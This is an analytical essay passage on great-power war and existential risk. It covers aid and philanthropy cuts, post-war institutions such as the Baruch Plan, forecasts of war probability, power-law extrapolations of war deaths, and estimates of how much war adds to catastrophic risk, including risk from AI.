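Britain has still promised £1.25 billion to the vaccine alliance Gavi and £850 million to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The Alliance for Reducing Antimicrobial Resistance, which campaigns against the cuts, says that laboratories and supply chains paid for by the Global Fund were critical during Covid-19. The loss of protection is therefore smaller than the list of closures suggests. Lost expertise may be harder to replace. Health Policy Watch's *Drastic UK Aid Cuts Hit Fragile African Health Systems* reports a warning from Sarah Champion, who chairs the parliamentary committee on aid, that the Foreign Office could lose key experts when it most needs them.

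The British aid minister, Jenny Chapman, wrote in a letter summarised by Beyond the Vote (2026) that Germany, France and Sweden had "all made the same choice". This describes Germany poorly, since it can now borrow for most of its military spending.

In a more ambiguous case, the war in Ukraine probably contributed to a cut to health funding in the European Union's 2024 budget revision. *First-ever revision of the EU's long-term budget* (Kowald, Pari and Gallo, 2024) explains that governments found €17 billion in grants for Ukraine while taking €1 billion from the EU's health programme and €2.1 billion from research. On paper, new national contributions covered the Ukraine grants, and the cuts helped to pay for other priorities, mainly migration. But governments made the cuts to limit their own contributions, which would have been much smaller without the Ukraine grants.

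### Why the MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field

According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, once provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for nuclear peace and arms reduction. He lists both its withdrawal and the invasion of Ukraine as reasons nuclear risk has risen. Readers could easily assume that the war caused the withdrawal.

At the end of 2020, the MacArthur Foundation decided to wind down its nuclear security funding, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It announced the decision early in 2021, a year before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion cannot have caused it. Nuclear work was one of the foundation's "big bets", time-limited programmes with a midpoint review, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. After the review, the foundation saw no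 "line of sight" to its goals in the time available, according to its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. Growing hostility between the nuclear powers may have made those goals look further off, but the foundation did not give that as its reason. It also wound down three other big bets within a few years, which suggests a general change of strategy.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not change the MacArthur Foundation's decision to stop funding nuclear work. In August 2022 the foundation announced its last 14 grants, worth over $6 million, and confirmed that it was leaving the field, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees* (2022). The grants were part of a $30 million final programme, on top of about $100 million in grants between 2015 and 2020. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that the nuclear field suffered more than the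 other fields the foundation left, because it had so few other donors.

No comparable donor had replaced MacArthur by the second year of the war. Founders Pledge responded by advising donors to fund neglected work on what happens after the first nuclear explosion, such as crisis hotlines and ways to stop a small nuclear war from growing. Longview Philanthropy, another adviser to donors, had staff working on nuclear weapons.

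Even small grants can matter if they influence a government. Research funded by the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, helped persuade Congress in 1991 to spend part of the defence budget on securing Soviet nuclear weapons. The programme later helped dismantle thousands of warheads and missiles.

### Wartime agencies that lasted

War can also lead governments to hire staff and set up laboratories that later protect people from other dangers. In 1942 the American government opened an office in Atlanta to control malaria around military bases in the South. It became the Communicable Disease Center in 1946 and is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Britain set up emergency public health laboratories in 1939 because it feared that bombing would cause epidemics or that an enemy would spread disease deliberately. The laboratories became a permanent national service after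 the war.

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of American wartime research, closed in 1947. Some of its medical contracts passed to the National Institutes of Health, which built them into a large system of university grants. In *America, Jump-Started*, Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat (2023) compared places that received more and less of the office's money and found that wartime research helped to create local clusters of inventors and high-technology firms, an effect still visible in the 1970s. The office had also overseen early work on the atomic bomb, so it contributed to a new catastrophic risk as well as to stronger medical research.

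Wars can also leave governments with more money. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman (1961) studied British public spending from 1890 to 1955 and found that it jumped in each world war and never fell back to its old level. People had got used to higher taxes, which could then pay for peacetime services.

Civil defence has a more uneven record. Finland kept emergency stockpiles after the Cold War and opened its store of medical masks in March 2020, when much of Europe was short of them. The United States had stored more than 2,000 portable hospitals in case of nuclear war, but stopped maintaining them in the 1970s. The malaria office survived partly because it found other diseases to work on, whereas stored hospitals have no everyday use and are easy to cut once the fear of war fades.

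All of these agencies belonged to countries whose cities and governments survived the war. A nuclear war could destroy such agencies faster than it created new ones.

### The League, the United Nations and the Baruch Plan

After both world wars, the victors tried to build institutions to prevent another. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, had a similar aim.

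| | League of Nations, 1920 | United Nations, 1945 | Baruch Plan, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers outside at the start | United States, Germany, Soviet Union | Germany and Japan | Never began |
| Could one great power block action against itself? | Not formally, but it could leave | Yes, with a veto | No |
| Result | Failed to stop World War II | Still exists | Soviet Union rejected it |

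The League of Nations could not make a great power obey. Japan left in 1933 after the League condemned its seizure of Manchuria. When Italy invaded Ethiopia two years later, members imposed sanctions but left out oil, because Britain and France still hoped for Italian help against Germany.

The founders of the United Nations gave the strongest states a veto so that they would join and stay. Russia's veto also prevented the Security Council from stopping its invasion of Ukraine. But an institution that fails to prevent war can still reduce other risks. The League of Nations' health organisation began by fighting typhus in eastern Europe and built an early system for reporting epidemics. Its successor, the World Health Organization, led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, to which both the United States and the Soviet Union contributed during the Cold War.

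The Baruch Plan would have taken more power away from governments than either body. It grew out of a report by American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would fail because a country could too easily switch its nuclear industry to making bombs, so they wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. Inspectors would then not have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one would already be a violation.

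Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan, added punishments that no country could veto. Moscow strongly objected, because Western countries and their allies had a majority in the United Nations. The two sides also disagreed over whether inspections or disarmament should come first. In July 1946, a few weeks after the talks began, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

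Historians disagree about whether better terms would have succeeded. In August 1945 Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he may have wanted one whatever the United States offered. A similar plan for AI would face another difficulty because several companies in at least two rival countries now build frontier AI, whereas one government controlled all the world's atomic bombs in 1946.

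Timing helps explain why the Allies agreed on the United Nations but not on the Baruch Plan. They negotiated most of the UN's design in 1944 and early 1945, while they still needed one another to defeat Germany and Japan. By the time Baruch presented his plan, that reason to compromise was gone. Governments that want to control a dangerous technology after a war may therefore do better to negotiate with their allies before the war ends.

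### New rivalry or lasting domination

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2001) compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argued that a dominant victor has reason to limit its own power, because weaker states will then cooperate willingly and the arrangements may last after its power declines. Democracies find this easier, since other countries can see how they make decisions and try to influence them. After 1945 the United States built alliances and trade institutions that included West Germany and Japan. The Soviet Union stayed outside most of them, so the arrangements that kept peace within the West also formed one side of the Cold War.

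Allies can become rivals soon after winning a war. The United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together in 1945, and by June 1948 Soviet forces were blockading West Berlin.

A future great-power war may not have a clear victor. Nuclear-armed governments have strong reasons to stop before one of them collapses, which makes a ceasefire more likely than a surrender. The Korean War stopped with an armistice in 1953, but there is still no peace treaty, and North Korea has since built nuclear weapons. If a war over Taiwan left China holding part of the island, as happened in some of the CSIS war games, both sides would probably start preparing for another war.

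Lasting domination would require a victory so complete that nobody could challenge the winner later. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. American leaders did not try, partly because they had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, voters wanted their soldiers home, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. A country whose AI could overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents might not face the same limits.

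Dictatorships have usually ended because foreigners defeated them, because a leader died without a capable successor, or because soldiers and officials stopped obeying. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and AI systems could take over much of the work of watching and policing people. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. With a 0.1% chance each year, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a century and a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

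In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate covers every route to such a government, including peaceful ones, and he wrote it before the recent progress in AI.

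## How likely a great-power war is and how much risk it adds

Great powers have fought about two wars a century over the past 500 years, according to 80,000 Hours. If that rate still holds, the chance of a war starting in any given year is about 2%. If each year is also independent, the chance of avoiding war for 80 years is 0.98^80, or about 20%, so the chance of at least one war is about 80%.

The rate depends on which wars historians count. The figure of two a century comes from studies of "general wars", which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill soldiers on a very large scale. Wars between just two great powers were more common. But seven studies of general wars that Levy reviewed average 1.5 a century, which would lower the 80-year chance to 70%.

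### Has the risk fallen since 1945?

If great-power wars had continued at their earlier rate, there would have been only about a 20% chance of the peace since 1945 lasting this long. This is some evidence that such wars have become less likely, and there are plausible reasons for a decline. Nuclear weapons made them far more destructive. Democracies almost never fight each other, and their share of the world's countries has grown from under 10% in 1945 to about half. World exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so a war would disrupt much more trade. Governments can also take disputes to the United Nations and other international bodies.

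Some of these reasons don't explain peace between the great powers well. Democracy can't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war, and neither China nor Russia is a democracy now. Trade was also booming just before World War I. Nuclear deterrence is the best candidate, but it might not reduce the expected number of deaths. If nuclear weapons make great-power wars a tenth as common but ten times as deadly, that number stays the same.

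Long periods with few large wars can happen by luck. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and defined the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then simulated histories in which the wars began on their real dates but each had a size drawn at random from the historical record. In 62% of these histories, at least one period was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The recent pattern would have to continue for about another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck.

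This doesn't show that the risk is unchanged, because large wars are so rare that the test could easily miss a real decline. Clauset rules out only a dramatic one. He also counts wars between any two states, so more wars in the Middle East and South-East Asia could hide a fall in wars among the great powers. Before 1920, the dataset also leaves out most of the non-European world and many of its wars, because it includes only countries with diplomatic missions in Britain and France.

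In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no steady decline since the early nineteenth century in how readily states use force against each other. But great-power wars are such a small share of all conflicts that a fall in their number would barely affect his results.

*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tries to make up for the small number of wars by adding data on how often writers use certain words. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks violence has declined, suggested the idea. The method assumes that vocabulary and battle deaths changed at the same time, which is a strong assumption because people could start to write differently about war without fighting any less.

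Clare combined the optimistic and pessimistic views in a single estimate. Before accounting for the long peace, he gave a 65% chance that the old rate of 2% a year still applied and a 35% chance that it had fallen to 0.4%. Seventy-seven years of peace had a 21% chance at the higher rate and a 73% chance at the lower one. Bayes' rule therefore roughly reverses the weights, to 35% for the higher rate and 65% for the lower. The chance of a major war in the following 77 years is 79% at the higher rate and 27% at the lower one, for a weighted average of 45%.

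The estimate depends less on the starting weights than on how far the annual risk is assumed to have fallen. Someone who began 80% sure of the old rate would reach 55%, and someone who began 40% sure would reach 35%. With Clare's own starting weights, the estimate would be 29% if the optimistic view were that the annual risk had fallen by 95% instead of 80%.

### Current forecasts

Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has run questions on great-power wars for several years. 80,000 Hours quotes its forecasts from 2023. The newer forecasts for wars between two countries are from late 2025, and the newer world-war forecast is from 2026. The two-country forecasts appear alongside the question *China Russia war by 2035* (havlickova.blanka, 2021), where the forecast was 2%.

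| Event | 2023 forecast | Newer forecast |
|---|---|---|
| US–China war before 2035 | 17% | 12% |
| China–India war by 2035 | 19% | 12% |
| US–Russia war before 2050 | 20% | 9% |
| World war before 2050 | 20% | 22% |

A forecast of war by a fixed date should fall as the date approaches, even if the annual risk stays constant. This effect alone would have lowered the US–China forecast from 17% to about 14%, which accounts for most of its drop. It would have lowered the US–Russia forecast only to about 18%, but that forecast fell further, so forecasters do seem to have become less worried about that war.

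The world-war forecast comes from Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, which has about 3,300 forecasters. The forecast was 25% earlier in 2026. A war counts only if it causes more than 10 million deaths and involves countries with over 30% of the world's economic output or over half its population.

That threshold makes the 22% look high next to the other forecasts. *US China war before 2035* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) links to a related question that gave a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2050. If the three wars are independent, combining this with the US–Russia and China–India figures in the table gives a 32% chance of at least one. About two-thirds of such wars would have to kill more than 10 million people to be consistent with a 22% chance of a world war, unless other wars could also qualify. The inconsistency may arise because different people answer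 each question, and only about 60 had answered the one about a US–China war before 2050.

In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare forecasts a one-in-three chance of a war before 2050 with a great power on each side and at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III* quotes an Atlantic Council survey from early 2025 in which 40% of respondents expected a world war within a decade. The 40% is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one.

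### Why a few wars cause most of the deaths

The median war in the dataset killed about 8,000 soldiers, but the mean is 334,000. World War II caused 16.6 million battle deaths, more than half the total for all 95 wars. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large wars are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

Many researchers describe war sizes with a power law. In Clauset's version, the chance that a war kills at least x soldiers is proportional to x^−0.53, so wars at least ten times as large are about 3.4 times rarer. To show how strange this is, he imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law but had the same average as now. Most people would be tiny, about 60,000 would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

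The power law fits only wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, of which there are just 51. If it continues to hold, there is a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as World War II. This figure depends on treating every war as a random draw from the same distribution, whoever is fighting, even though a border clash between China and India has far more potential to grow than one between two small countries with no powerful allies.

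*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 to study how wars become so large. From one year to the next, a war was about as likely to become ten times as deadly as it was to become a tenth as deadly. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states remained at risk of getting worse. Simulations without escalation produced too few large wars.

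This implies that nobody can tell from the first months of a war how large it will become. But the evidence on wars between states is thin, since only 18 in the data lasted more than a year, and none of those involved two nuclear-armed great powers fighting each other. A nuclear exchange could also kill most of its victims within hours, which yearly figures from conventional wars cannot help predict.

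### From past wars to human extinction

Braumoeller extended a power law far beyond the largest war on record and estimated that any given war has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. Clauset's version of the power law gives a similar result. About 54% of wars pass 7,061 battle deaths, and a war with 8 billion battle deaths would be 1.1 million times larger. The chance of a war reaching that size is therefore 0.54 × (1.1 million)^−0.53, or about 1 in 3,000.

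Small errors in the curve make a big difference that far out. The exponent has a standard error of 0.07. Shifting it by that amount in either direction changes the estimated probability to about 1 in 1,100 or 1 in 8,000, even if the power law itself is correct.

If a new war starts every two years, Braumoeller's figure implies a 1.5% risk of extinction from the 50 wars in a century. Clare used the same approach, but allowed for the possibility that wars have become less dangerous, and estimated a risk of just under 1% by 2100 (Clare and Martin, 2022, *How bad could a war get?*).

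The extrapolation goes too far beyond the data to trust. A war with 8 billion battle deaths would be about 480 times larger than World War II. The estimate is also too high in one respect, because the curve doesn't account for the fact that an army would find it harder and harder to reach the remaining people and leaders would have every reason to stop. Other errors lower the estimate. Civilians would make up many of the dead, so extinction would take fewer than 8 billion battle deaths, and the nineteenth-century data may make modern wars look safer than they are.

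Estimates of extinction risk from war depend heavily on which curve is fitted to past wars. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Vasco Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to annual war deaths as a share of the world's population. The best-fitting power law gave an extinction risk of 0.012% a year, while the median across all 111 curves was about 1 in 16 trillion, roughly two billion times smaller. Grilo also points out that a power law sets no upper limit on deaths. It gives a war that kills 8 billion people the same chance of reaching 80 billion deaths as a war that kills 800 million has of reaching 8 billion, even though there are not 80 billion people to kill.

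Clare replied that his own estimates had probably been too high but that Grilo's was too low. He could not believe that a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads and active research on biological weapons would have an extinction-level war only once in trillions of years. Grilo had meant the figure as a starting point based on past wars, before considering evidence about today's weapons. Much of their disagreement is about whether to combine the curves with an average, which depends heavily on the few that allow for enormous wars, or a median, which almost ignores them. The historical data don't show which is better, so past wars can help estimate the chance of another war as bad as World War II but are almost no help with the chance of extinction.

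### How much risk a war would add

Most of the ways a war could cause an existential catastrophe don't require it to kill everyone by itself. A more general measure is the difference a war makes to total risk:

added risk = p × (risk with a war − risk without one)

Ord guesses that total risk is one in six and that war accounts for a tenth of it. The possibility of war therefore adds about 1.7 percentage points, raising the risk from 15% to 16.7%. If the chance of war is 45% and the risk without a war is 15%, the risk with a war must be 18.7% for the average to be 16.7%. A war would then add 3.7 points, raising total risk by about a quarter.

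The less likely a war is, the worse it must be to account for the same 1.7 points.

| Chance of war | Risk without a war | Implied risk with a war |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 23.3% |
| 45% | 15% | 18.7% |
| 80% | 15% | 17.1% |

Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of a tenth but thinks war is unlikely must therefore think that a war would be extremely dangerous. Ord did not say what probability of war he had in mind.

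These figures overstate the effect of the fighting, because Ord's tenth also covers the threat of war. A world that happens to avoid war this century would still have arms races and mistrust, so its risk would be higher than 15%. If half of the 1.7 points came from the threat, a century without a war would have a risk of 15.8% and one with a war 17.7%. The fighting would then add 1.9 points instead of 3.7. Nobody has a good basis for choosing one half over one tenth or nine tenths.

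### Two narrower estimates

Clare estimated a 1–2% chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war before 2100. He divided the risk into separate paths and gave each step a probability. He left out the general effects of international tension because he was too unsure about them, so his estimate should be lower than Ord's if they agreed on everything else.

Nearly all of Clare's total comes from future weapons technology. He thought the great powers would more likely than not invent transformative new weapons. In a war, he put the chance that someone would use them at 30–70%, and the chance that their use would cause an existential catastrophe at 0.5–25%. Multiplying these figures by a 50% chance of invention gives a risk of 0.075% to almost 9% if there is a war. The model also includes a smaller chance that someone uses such weapons without a war, so the total is not purely the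 effect of fighting.

80,000 Hours gives a range of 0.05% to 2% for the chance that a war directly does serious damage to humanity's long-term future this century. For the bottom of the range, Clare started from an earlier estimate that nuclear weapons have a 0.01% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He guessed that a major war would be responsible for half of that, or 0.005%. He assumed similar amounts for biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional fighting, which gives 0.025% in total. For the top of the range, he reduced Braumoeller's 1.5% to 1% because it seemed too high. He then doubled both ends to allow for wars that leave survivors but permanently change the world for the worse.

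| Estimate | Added risk | What it covers | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.7 points over a century | Fighting and the threat of war | A guessed share of a guessed total |
| Clare | 1–2% by 2100 | War, its aftermath and new weapons | Guesses for each step |
| 80,000 Hours | 0.05–2% this century | Direct effects of war | The size of past wars, and guesses about weapons |

The estimates overlap around 1–2%, but this is weak evidence that they are right because they are not independent. Clare produced two of the three estimates in the table, and he knew Ord's figure and noted that his own lined up well with it. The estimates also measure different things. Ord estimates that fighting and tension together add 1.7 points, while Clare reaches a similar total for a narrower set of causes. If tension accounts for much of Ord's figure, Clare is more pessimistic than Ord about war.

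Estimates of how much war adds to AI risk depend heavily on which effects are counted. Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If a war raised that by a hundredth of its value, to 10.1%, a 45% chance of war would add 0.045 percentage points, nine times what 80,000 Hours allows for AI at the bottom of its range. The two figures are compatible because the 80,000 Hours range excludes indirect effects, such as a breakdown in cooperation on AI safety, which could easily be larger than everything the range includes.

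### Where the estimates could go wrong

The simplest mistake is to add the risk from war to the risks from nuclear weapons and AI, which counts some disasters twice. Ord's one-in-six total includes the 1.7 percentage points he attributes to war, since a wartime nuclear exchange or AI accident is already counted under nuclear weapons or AI. Similarly, half of the nuclear risk in the 80,000 Hours estimate is also part of the risk from war.

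Wars and other catastrophes may also have the same causes. Reckless leaders, for example, could both start wars and neglect AI safety. Suppose that a century is equally likely to have aggressive or cautious governments. Aggressive governments have a 60% chance of war and a 20% chance of some other catastrophe, while cautious ones have a 20% chance of war and a 10% chance of another catastrophe. Within each group, war makes no difference to the chance of another catastrophe. Yet that chance would be 17.5% in centuries with a war and 13.3% in centuries without a war. This gap of about four points is larger than the one implied by Ord's figures, even though preventing war would not reduce the risk of another catastrophe in this example. Estimating how much risk war adds requires comparing the same world with and without a war, which is much harder than comparing a violent world with a peaceful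 one.

Ord's doubts about double catastrophes also apply to war. In 2020 he put the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If a war made that extinction ten times as likely, and the chance of war were 45%, the added risk would be only 0.04 percentage points. Clare similarly estimated that if a great-power war happened, the chance of a later disaster killing all the weakened survivors would be around 1 in 10,000.

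War can add more risk by slightly worsening a danger that is already large than by greatly worsening a small one. If a war raised Ord's 10% risk from AI by a tenth, to 11%, it would add 0.45 percentage points at the same chance of war, about 11 times as much as the tenfold increase in the pandemic risk. Ord made the same point about climate change, which he thought could matter most by straining governments and slightly raising the risks from AI and engineered diseases. Small changes in how carefully governments handle AI are therefore probably more important than dramatic stories in which a plague follows a war. Wiblin and colleagues also discuss a possible bias toward such stories, since each extra detail makes a story more vivid but less likely.

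A war might last only a few years, so it also matters when the added risk would occur. If a risk of 15% were spread evenly over a century, any five years would contain about 0.75 percentage points of it. A five-year war that added 3.7 points during the fighting alone would make those years about six times as dangerous as usual. That seems high for an average war, though it might be reasonable for one fought while governments were racing to build the first superhuman AI systems. Otherwise, much of the added risk would have to come from the war's aftermath.

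Some wars would lower the risk, for example by slowing AI development or frightening governments into better agreements. The formula allows for this because it uses the average difference. If four wars in five lowered the risk by one point and the fifth raised it by 15, war would add 2.2 points on average. None of the three estimates measures the reductions separately, so it is unclear how fully their authors considered them.

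### Whether smaller wars matter nearly as much

Most research on war and advanced AI concentrates on the great powers. In August 2026, Kempkey and colleagues questioned whether other wars deserve so much less attention. They started with the hypothesis that, as AI improves, civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states are a much less important source of catastrophic risk than great-power war. The alternative was that their importance is within a factor of ten of that of great-power war. The researchers looked at whether smaller wars could lead to a great-power war, worsen catastrophic terrorism or increase the danger of losing control of AI.

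The model for the first route multiplies four factors: how often smaller wars happen, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often attempts to calm the situation fail. A second model covers indirect effects, such as damaged trust and the testing of new weapons. The researchers reviewed research and historical cases to judge whether AI was likely to raise or lower each factor. They used the British intelligence services' scale of terms, such as "likely" and "realistic possibility", and did not put numbers into either model.

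They concluded that the evidence gives little support to their starting hypothesis for great-power war and terrorism. They thought the link to loss of control of AI was too speculative to judge either way, because it depends on smaller states or armed groups getting very capable systems.

Dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts led to no direct war between the superpowers, but Kempkey and colleagues argue that the danger was high and that governments managed it, sometimes narrowly. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. In a study of 58 cases in which a great power had promised to defend an ally, opponents escalated anyway in 41%. The absence of a superpower war is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If there were 40 proxy conflicts and each had a 7% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still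 be about a 5% chance that none did.

Proxy wars can also help great powers avoid fighting each other, because a government can deny its involvement and back down more easily. From 2014 Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine to pursue its aims without open war. Its confrontation with NATO became much more dangerous in 2022, when Russia stopped relying on proxies and invaded.

The method cannot show that the risk from smaller wars is within a factor of ten of the risk from great-power war, because it estimates the direction of each effect but not its size. A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 could count as a "likely" increase. The researchers also didn't estimate the risk from great-power war, so there is no figure to compare the smaller wars with. They acknowledge that the spread of military AI appears in several of their routes, so they may have counted it more than once.

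The threshold may be easier to meet than it looks, though. World War I grew out of a conflict between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. If even one great-power war in ten starts as a smaller war that spreads, smaller wars account for a tenth of the risk from great-power war through that route alone. That share is already included in the great-power risk, so keeping a regional war from spreading would reduce both totals.
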